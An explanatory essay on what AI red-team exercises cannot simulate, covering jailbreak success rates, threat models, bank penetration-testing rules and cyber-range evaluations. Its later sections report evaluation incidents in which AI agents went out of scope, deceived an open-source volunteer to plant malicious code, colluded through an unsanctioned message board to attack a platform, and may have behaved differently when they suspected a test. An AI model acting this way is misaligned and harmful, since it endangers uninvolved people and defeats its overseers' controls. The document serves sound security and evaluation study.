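# What AI Red Teaming Cannot Simulate, and How Reports Should State Those Limits

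## What an AI red team exercise tests and reports

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. A red team might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or plant a hidden command in a document that an AI assistant will later read. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests both before and after a model's release. Each test, called an exercise, has a set target, team and time limit, and ends with a report. Real attackers aren't bound by these limits, so anyone who relies on the report needs to know what the team tried, how hard it tried and what it did not test.

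### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams probe the security of classified computer systems. Businesses and other agencies later adopted the practice, and a network security team today may look for security flaws in software, test door locks and send fake emails to staff.

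Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's early work as a mix of ordinary security testing and attempts to fool older machine-learning models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming event up to that time.

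People in the field still disagree about what AI red teaming covers. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and industry. Most participants agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, and they acknowledged that it had no established best practices (CSET, 2025). A footnote adds that some red teamers also count safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly than any of these, as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds anything, and they argue that testing a finished model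 misses much of its purpose.

Most published work is narrower than that. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a fragmented field without standard methods, in which most effort goes into jailbreaks, or techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Two companies can both report that they red teamed a model even though their tests had very little in common.

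### The steps of an exercise

An AI red team exercise starts with the choice of a target, and the narrowest choice is a model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, includes a jailbreak test of this kind. OpenAI ran the test "without the full set of safeguards we use in production" and presents the result as a measure of one layer of defence.

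A team can instead attack a product or an agent, meaning a model together with the software around it and any tools it can use. The weakness it finds may have nothing to do with the model. Microsoft's team tested an AI video-processing application and found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

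The widest target is the organisation that runs the system, including its staff, suppliers and decisions. Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teams to question each one. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI.

According to CSET, most exercises test a single model in isolation. This is largely because testers have limited time. But Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. They add that secure parts can combine into a vulnerable system, and that good controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. Finding a model secure or insecure therefore does not show that the product is the same. Sinha and colleagues also report the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally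 different from other software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. This may be a fair concern about how to organise bug bounties and disclosure, but it is less convincing for targets like the video application, where an AI specialist who tested only the model would have missed the vulnerability.

Once the target is chosen, the team and its host (the organisation whose system is under attack) write a threat model, which describes the attacker, their goal, access and resources, and what counts as success. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who can send messages to someone whose AI assistant summarises their email. The scammer hides instructions in a message, and the attack succeeds if the assistant obeys them and shows the user a malicious link. Microsoft's team prefers to start from the harm and work backwards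 to the attacks that could cause it. It also drops attacks that cannot work on the target, such as instructions written in an encoding that a small model cannot read.

Preparing a red team to imitate one attacker can make it harder to imitate another. In a separate survey of testing tools, CSET compares choosing tools for a red team to a bank testing its vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a con artist provides personnel files, because a con artist carrying lockpicks would only make employees suspicious. In this example, burglary and deception are two threat classes, which are groups of attacks that share a route or a kind of attacker. One threat class for AI is supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with the data or software that goes into a model.

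The threat model also determines which failures the team treats as important. OpenAI's card prioritizes methods that work across many harmful cyber requests over tricks that work for a single task. The company reasons that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new trick at each turn would steeply increase the effort an attack requires. That seems sensible for a long intrusion. It applies less well to an attacker who needs only one answer, and an exercise built on that reasoning will produce little evidence about such an attacker.

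The rules of engagement come next, and they set the agreed limits on what the red team may attack, how and when. For the email assistant, they might allow attacks on test accounts and forbid any contact with real customers' mail. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the same document also state when the team may publish, who warns other affected companies, and what legal protection testers have if they act in good faith.

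People, software or both can carry out the attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a human exercise in which participants got access to a defended model and tried to find one method that would draw detailed answers to all eight of a set of harmful questions. Participants reported their own development time. In an automated exercise, one model typically writes the attacks, the target responds, and another model judges the responses. The nonprofit FAR.AI used a third arrangement in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of 67 known jailbreak building blocks, a small sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations. A team's effort budget is the hours, money, queries and computing power it can use. These budgets vary widely. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000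 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

A judge then decides which attempts worked. In Anthropic's exercise, the judge was a language model that graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a model with no safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so 65 successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 0.65. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as a statistical estimate and stresses how much it depends on the definition of success. For example, defining an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but useless.

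Scoring errors in real exercises can be hard to notice. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used an AI model to score results, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. Bullwinkel and colleagues find AI judges good enough for identifying hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they bring in specialists for those subjects.

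The most important result in many recent reports is whether the team found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Timm and colleagues used random search to find 63 in xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each. The threshold varies, so a method could easily count as universal in one exercise but not in another. Anthropic's exercise required a method that worked on all eight questions, whereas FAR.AI counts any method that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of its five areas of misuse.

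The exercise ends with a report. Sinha and colleagues describe the established practice in network security, where the red team demonstrates each weakness and argues that it is serious, then works with the host on a fix. Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks and leaves them to product teams, which have the resources to deal with them. Reports also have to reach other companies with the same problem. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

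A red team exercise has a clean result when it finds no attack that succeeds by the exercise's own criteria. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, reports that about 3,000 hours of human red teaming produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that consistently worked on all ten target questions. Participants did get some answers, and success rates varied substantially across the questions.

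The value of such a result depends partly on coverage, the portion of possible attacks and harms that the exercise examined. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the ideal as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Actual exercises fall well short of this, and a large team does not guarantee broad coverage. In late 2024, 457 people enrolled in a public exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it covered only three scenarios: a meal planner that might give harmful advice, a travel adviser that might get facts wrong, and a film guide that might reveal spoilers.

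### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses, because the next attempt, a different team's attempt or a kind of attack nobody on the team considered might have worked. The CSET workshop account makes this central to its criticism of current practice, arguing that people treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety when the results are only a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The outcome may change if the model, its safeguards or the members of the team change.

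In its July 2026 tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It tested a fixed set of attacks, and its rules excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and is an author of its leaderboard report, so the two accounts don't come from rival testers.

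With the older GPT-5.5, the order was reversed, and the jailbreak came before the clean result. The Decoder reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. FAR.AI's later clean result for GPT-5.5 could reflect those updates, the narrower set of attacks, or both, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

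Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because the judge that scored them may be wrong and a real weakness may not be serious. Sinha and colleagues note a common criticism that some jailbreak researchers never check whether an attacker could have found the same material through a web search.

A failed attack is some evidence that a system's defenses are good, as CSET's survey of tools allows, and it is better evidence after a week of serious effort than after an afternoon. Effort can also be informative when an attack succeeds, because it can reveal improvements that a list of broken and unbroken models would hide. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK institute had broken every frontier system they examined, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

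Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024, would probably say that much of the criticism mistakes the purpose of red teaming. They describe the aim as discovery and contrast it with safety benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of tests for harms that people already know how to define. A red team can look for harms that have no test yet. For instance, their team built a working demonstration of an automated voice scam, and in another operation found that a model that handled both text and images was much easier to subvert through the images. Neither finding depends on an estimate of what the team missed, and one confirmed failure is enough to start work on a repair.

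They also doubt that anyone could certify safety, citing theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They think the work never ends, and that the practical goal is to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker, through repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models.

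This is a good defence of red teaming as an engineering practice, and the asymmetry does little damage there. It causes more trouble when a clean result is shared outside the company. The engineers who received the findings know which attacks the team tried and when it stopped, while an outside reader sees only that nobody found a universal jailbreak and may take the model to be safe. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states next to its two clean results that they are "not a certificate of safety". Under its accompanying standard, a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

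## How an exercise's rules and test environment differ from a real attack

A red team testing an AI company's safeguards is not allowed to bribe an employee or break into a supplier, as a criminal could, and it has many less obvious limits too. These limits are of three kinds. A limit by budget goes away if the team gets more hours, people, queries or computing power. A limit by rule goes away only if someone with authority over the exercise, such as a lawmaker or the host, lets the team do more. A limit in principle would remain even with unlimited money and permission. For example, nobody can test a model version that does not exist yet.

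The kind of limit affects what a reader can do about it. If a team skipped an attack for lack of time, someone can pay for a longer exercise. If a rule prohibited the attack, extra time won't help, and the reader needs other evidence, such as an audit or the record of past incidents. If no exercise could simulate the attack, the reader may have to trust the result less.

### What red teams may not do

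European rules for testing banks state the legal limits unusually clearly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems as known criminals or hostile states might. The testers must stay within the agreed scope, and they may not destroy equipment without authorisation, change data in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt critical services. They may deceive people, however, and the European Central Bank (ECB)'s handbook for these tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), mentions collecting employees' passwords, sending people into the firm under a false identity, and tricking staff by email, by phone or in person. The ECB wants lawyers to check such plans first, since the firm's consent settles many but not all of the legal questions.

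A test under these rules can show whether an employee would believe a lie, but not whether one would accept a bribe. It can show that an attacker could reach the payment system, but the testers then have to stop, so nobody learns how the bank would cope if payments failed for a week. Most AI exercises don't test employees at all. Majumdar and colleagues write that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. This is a large gap, because an employee with the right access can switch off a filter without using a jailbreak.

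A host can also consent only to attacks on what it owns, so a supplier that has not agreed stays off limits. The ECB allows tests that include service providers, but it recommends keeping the number of parties small because organising the test quickly becomes complex. Even after every party has agreed, the budget still limits the test's scope.

The host can give its red team too little or too much access to imitate a real attacker. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers of open models have the complete model, and that nobody can fix those models after release. A team that only types into a chat window is imitating a much weaker attacker. But Majumdar and colleagues describe AI red teaming as usually taking place in a controlled setting with the developer's help, and a helpful developer may tell the team things that an outsider would need months to find out. This limit comes mostly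 from the exercise's rules, and it is often easy to lift because the host can decide to share more.

### Skills, versions and surroundings

Testers can only try what they know how to do. The Commission requires a bank's external red team to have a manager with at least five years of experience and at least two other testers with two years each. A bank that cannot find such people may hire others if it takes steps to reduce the risk. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who red-team AI have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law and ethics, and that most testing is only in English. If an English-speaking team finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that attacks in Thai would fail. More money would solve much of this problem, because the team could hire Thai speakers.

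The target also changes after the test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help. The institute therefore tested a version that the public never used. Retesting after each update would narrow this gap, though cost is the obstacle for most developers. Even in principle, retesting cannot close the gap completely, because the developer can always update the model again.

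A test environment can also miss failures that would occur in the real system. Sinha and colleagues note that some AI failures appear only in rare or critical situations, or come from a particular piece of data that takes effect much later in a chain of software. A test copy filled with invented customers may not contain that data. The team could attack the live system instead, as bank testers do, but the ECB warns that this can crash critical systems or lose and expose data. A more faithful copy requires money and a live test requires permission, so the limit can come from the budget or the rules, depending on which option the team pursues.

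### Stages of an attack that AI papers leave out

Some of what AI red teams leave out has little to do with law or money. Sinha and colleagues compare AI red teaming with the older practice of red teaming computer networks, using a systematic review that covered 99 papers about AI and 69 about networks. Every one of the AI papers describes an attack on an AI component. None of them reports any of four other stages:

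- pre-engagement, when the team and host agree on scope and rules
- scanning, when the team looks for machines and services it could attack
- vulnerability analysis, when it works out which of these have weaknesses
- exploitation of ordinary software

The network papers cover more of the stages, but none of the 69 describes a team exploiting an AI component. No paper in either set describes an attacker who gets in through an ordinary software flaw and then manipulates the model behind it.

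A team may have completed a stage that its paper doesn't mention, because researchers publish what is new and may leave out familiar steps such as agreeing on scope with a host. Microsoft's test of a video application, for example, clearly examined ordinary software. But even if every team had a pre-engagement stage, its absence from the papers is a problem for readers. That stage is when a team and its host decide what not to test, so readers of all 99 papers would learn a lot about how models fail but very little about what the teams had agreed to leave out.

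In principle, red teams could avoid all of these omissions. Sinha and colleagues recommend adding AI specialists to network red teams, or security specialists to AI red teams, and having the combined team write down a specific threat model and keep to it.

### How bank tests make up for missing time

Bank testers work under most of the same limits, but their tests include ways to compensate. TIBER-EU, whose method the Commission's regulation mirrors, is meant to simulate attackers who are skilled, well funded and persistent. A red team with a fixed end date cannot be very persistent, so it receives several kinds of help under the framework.

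The first is intelligence, which an outside company gathers before the attack begins by studying which groups might target the bank, how they usually work and where the bank is exposed. The Commission estimates that this takes about four weeks. The testers and the intelligence company then write attack scenarios, which the ECB wants to combine the methods of several groups instead of copying a past attack. A real attacker would have to do much of this research alone.

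The active phase should last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope is wide or many parties take part. Only a small group inside the bank, the control team, knows about the test. The Commission wants it kept secret because security staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome.

If the testers cannot advance an attack on their own, the control team can give them a leg-up, which is information or access that lets them continue. The regulation allows this only when there is no other reasonable alternative, and it explicitly includes cases where the testers lack time or resources. The public authority overseeing the test must agree. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lists the leg-up process among the things to consider when drafting the plan.

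Suppose the testers spend five weeks trying to get into a bank through fake emails, and fail. The control team then gives them an ordinary employee's account, and in the remaining seven weeks they reach the payment system. Without that account, the bank would have learned only that its staff resisted five weeks of fake emails, and not that its inner defences are weak.

The leg-up cannot show whether an attacker would have obtained the account, how long that would have taken, or whether anyone would have noticed. The report should therefore say that the testers reached the payment system after being given an employee's account. A leg-up can also stand in for what a bribe would have bought, but it doesn't test whether the bank's staff would accept one. The control team also can't provide anything it does not have, such as an attack method that nobody has invented. Leg-ups therefore compensate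 well for limits by budget, partly for limits by rule, and not at all for limits in principle.

Under the regulation, the two sides can also agree, as a last resort, that the testers will continue after the defenders detect them. This arrangement is called catch-and-release. After the test, both sides replay the attack together and can return to scenarios that the testers did not finish.

Some AI exercises already use something like an access leg-up without calling it that. OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-5.6, for example, assumes that an attacker has already got past the outer safeguards. Copying the whole bank procedure would be harder. Banks normally take such a test once every three years, but its four weeks of intelligence gathering and 12 weeks of attack would fill most of the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and OpenAI released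 GPT-6 Astra in between. An AI developer could still borrow the easier parts, especially planning leg-ups and naming them in the findings.

### When the test favours the attacker

Artificial conditions can also make an attack easier than it would be in reality. One example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI used to measure how well AI models can hack. The model was the attacker here, whereas in AI red teaming it is usually the target, but the problem of interpretation is the same.

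AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest to date. It took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in. The models had to take administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut off its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

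Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The roughly five-hour figure in headlines was the fastest single run.

This was a rapid advance. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

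Several conditions in the Zero Energy test helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, an unplanned form of what bank testers call a leg-up. The models still had no login details, but according to Thesis9, AISI says they effectively started with a foothold.

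Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no person to steer them. The network was small and had no cloud services, which meant fewer ways in, and it had no real users to trick. AISI has no measurement of how much each difference from a real attack mattered, so nobody can calculate their net effect.

The result justifies the conclusion that both Astra models, given a foothold and with nobody watching, can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended network without human help and at low cost. AISI says this supports OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. The result does not show that the models could have got in from outside or stayed hidden from a security team, or that a member of the public could make the released version do the same.

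AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes what the models can do in the simulation, since better software around them or a larger budget might improve their performance. Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, where someone may be watching for attacks.

One comparison gives some idea of what difference defenders make. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a US government body, attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. Staff at one caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The red team still took over the whole Windows network at both and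 reached the systems each had named as its most sensitive.

The evidence from two organisations and a team of human attackers doesn't show how often a quick response would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, but it suggests that the missing defenders are not enough reason to dismiss the Zero Energy result. AISI plans to address the other main doubt by giving the next version of the exercise two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so that it can measure breaking in and moving around the network separately.

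### What realism costs

Making a test more realistic can make its results more convincing, but it also carries risks, as AISI found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which seven models attempted simulated attacks over 122 runs. The institute had given the models open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and the models needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

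In 10 of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

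AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had by then been going on for up to three days. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity, and it had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. The realistic setup was only part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where the instructions were correct.

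The agents also had no instruction to leave real people alone. AISI says it was not clear that earlier models needed one. A human red team signs its rules of engagement and can be taken to court for breaking them. AISI's experience suggests that an AI agent needs the same rules in writing, plus technical controls that still work if it ignores them.

Isolation can also fail. In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI later wrote that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. In its report, AISI refers to recent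 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that capable agents working inside a laboratory can cause harm, as can people misusing public models.

Testers have responded with tighter isolation and more simulation. AISI used to grant internet access by default in this kind of test, but now requires a reason for it, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It kept internet access off throughout its November tests of the Astra models on Zero Energy. It has also moved tests of the dangerous behaviour into simulation. In an evaluation AISI published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulated settings more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

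Isolating the agents from the internet seems like the right response, because the volunteer on that open-source project had not agreed to take part. But it makes the tests less informative. The July agents tried to deceive strangers, plant instructions for other people's AI systems and leave messages for one another on a public website. An isolated agent can try these things only if someone builds imitations of the strangers, the AI systems and the website, and the builders will include only the routes they have thought of. Now that the rules exclude the open internet, testers must rely on a substitute whose quality depends on the budget.

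### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Another weakness of simulation is that the model may notice it. Bank testers keep their work secret so that the defenders behave normally, but in AI red teaming the model is itself one of the defenders, and it reads every message the red team sends.

A chatbot that recognised a red team's questions might refuse more firmly than it would with a real user, and the report would make it look safer than it is. Conversely, an agent that takes its surroundings for a game may do things it would not do to real people. AISI looked into this after the July incident and found mixed evidence. It could not establish when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

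The same doubt affects the September simulation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as good at "respecting task boundaries", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding. The two organisations may have tested different things. Or Astra may respect boundaries when it takes them to be real and ignore them in what looks like a simulation, in which case AISI's figures would overstate the danger. The frequency of the attacks alone can't show which explanation is right.

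How well a red team can hide a test from the model depends on the target. To test a chatbot, the team can open ordinary accounts on the public product and send the same words a criminal would, so the model receives nothing that distinguishes the test from a real attack. Hiding the test is harder with an agent that can act on the world, because the test has to be harmless. At some point, the team must stop an email from arriving or a payment from going through. A larger budget can make that point harder to detect but cannot remove it, and a sufficiently capable agent may still find it.

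## Attackers who work for months or years

A red team exercise on an AI system may last an afternoon or a month, but some attackers stay with one target for more than a year. The extra time lets them make more attempts, which the host of an exercise can also get by hiring more people or paying for more computing power. Their other advantages are harder to buy because they depend on changes in the target or on decisions that other people make at their own pace.

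### What an attacker gains by taking longer

An attacker with months to spare can get to know a target, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Results from Timm and colleagues give some idea of how much. They drew 1,000 jailbreak combinations at random, and 18 (about 2%) were universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations by hand, and 231 (46%) were universal jailbreaks for the same model. For Grok 4.5, the rate rose from 6% to 77%. The red-teamer did not tune the combinations to any particular model, so these figures reflect general experience, and months of work on one model would presumably raise them further. The hand-picked attacks did best in the same subject areas as the random ones, which suggests that experience improved existing lines of attack more than it opened new ones.

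A short exercise can copy much of this advantage if the host hires people with the right experience and gives them documentation that an outsider would have to piece together, so the main limit is budget.

A patient attacker can also spread suspicious requests over many accounts and sessions so that none of them stands out. A red team can open many accounts at once, but it can't easily copy the slow pace. Some safeguards work only after the fact, such as the offline monitoring Anthropic uses alongside classifiers that block harmful requests immediately. If a test lasts two weeks and reviewers need three to connect the red team's accounts, the test ends before that safeguard can work, and the system looks weaker than it is. A short test can also make the system look stronger than it is, because 50 new accounts in a week are easier to notice than 50 in a year.

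Sometimes an attacker only has to wait for the target to change. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, Grok 4.3, or more, in four of the five areas. The exception was biological weapons, where the hand-picked attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Attackers can also use what they learned from one version against the next. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification.

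A red team can test every past version that the developer still has, which takes computing power but no waiting. It can't test next year's version, even in principle. Similarly, it can rehearse what might happen if a new administrator replaced a careful one, but it can't know who the new one will be.

Gaining trust may be the slowest part of such an attack, and money does little to speed it up. Whoever planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of open-source software, first spent years as a helpful contributor. A hundred red-teamers could not have earned the same trust in a week, because the people who grant it want to see someone behave well over time. An exercise that ends after a few weeks therefore cannot, even in principle, simulate this part of the attack.

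### How long real intruders stay hidden

Some of the best figures on attackers' patience come from companies that investigate network break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the Google-owned company carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder back into a network, averaged 393 days.

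About half of the intrusions were therefore discovered within two weeks, so a two-week exercise is not absurdly short for imitating an ordinary criminal, but it is much too short for imitating a spy. Even the 12-week minimum for the active phase of a bank test is only 84 days.

Some attackers avoid the wait by getting access from someone else. In 30% of ransomware cases, attackers got in through an earlier break-in, and Mandiant describes groups that specialise in gaining access and then selling it or handing it over. Giving a red team initial access is therefore not always unrealistic.

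Logs can also expire during a long intrusion. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping them, so after 393 days an organisation may have no record of how the intruder first got in. A short exercise doesn't have this problem because all its logs still exist, but the host could easily imitate it by withholding records of the team's first few days from the defenders.

These figures probably understate how long the most patient attackers work, since they leave out intruders who were never found and the preparation before a break-in. They also describe intrusions into ordinary networks, not attacks on AI models. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The 122-day figure is a reasonable starting point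 for planning against a spy inside an AI company's network, but a poor guide to how long someone will keep working on a jailbreak.

### How small chances add up

Persistence helps even if nothing about the target changes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

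1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's test results, has suitable values for p. One benchmark measures how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%, which Gray Swan defines as the "chance of a break within one attempt". For 50 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about a 51% chance of at least one break. The table also applies the formula to two other scores from the tracker.

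| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical (1.4%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, biological (2.9%) | Gemini 4 Neon, chemical (5.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

By this calculation, a lower attack success rate helps most against attackers who give up quickly. An attacker is more than three times as likely to have broken Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra after 10 attempts, but has probably broken both after 200.

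The formula holds only under conditions that real attacks rarely meet. First, it isn't obvious what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's chemical benchmark includes both single-message attacks and attacks that develop over a conversation. If a whole conversation counts as one attempt, 50 attempts could mean several hundred messages. But in its public contests, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt.

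The choice can change the result a great deal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, tested models in both ways. Single-message attacks worked 2.74% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 2.19% on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks over several messages worked 24.68% and 11.16% of the time, a much larger difference between the models. By the formula, one attack over several messages was about as likely to succeed as ten separate single messages on GPT-5.4, and about as likely as five on Claude Opus 4.5.

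Attempts also differ in skill and are not independent of one another. In contest figures on Gray Swan's tracker, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 of the red teamers, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, each with a 2.8% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded. Many of those who didn't may have sent a few messages and left, or the successful ones may have been far better at it. If skill explains much of the gap, the average rate is a poor guide to any one person's chances. A beginner who keeps rewording one bad idea could have much less than a 51% chance of success in 50 attempts, while an expert who learns from each refusal could have a higher one.

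Some requests are also much easier than others. Imagine a test with ten requests, where nine never work and the tenth works 14% of the time. The average is 1.4%, the same as Astra's score. What happens after 50 attempts depends on what the attacker wants:

- Someone who needs an answer to one particular request, which could be any of the ten, has about a 10% chance, because in nine cases out of ten the attempts are hopeless.
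- Someone who would accept any answer, and picks a request at random each time, has the full 51% chance.
- Someone who would accept any answer and knows which request is easy is almost certain to succeed.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real differences can be large too. Davies reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

The formula also leaves out the defender's response. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control among the main current safeguards, and a per-attempt rate may not reflect either. Both are already in use. The Next Web reported that OpenAI banned the accounts of hundreds of ChatGPT users who began asking about poisons and biological weapons after it upgraded the model in the summer of 2025.

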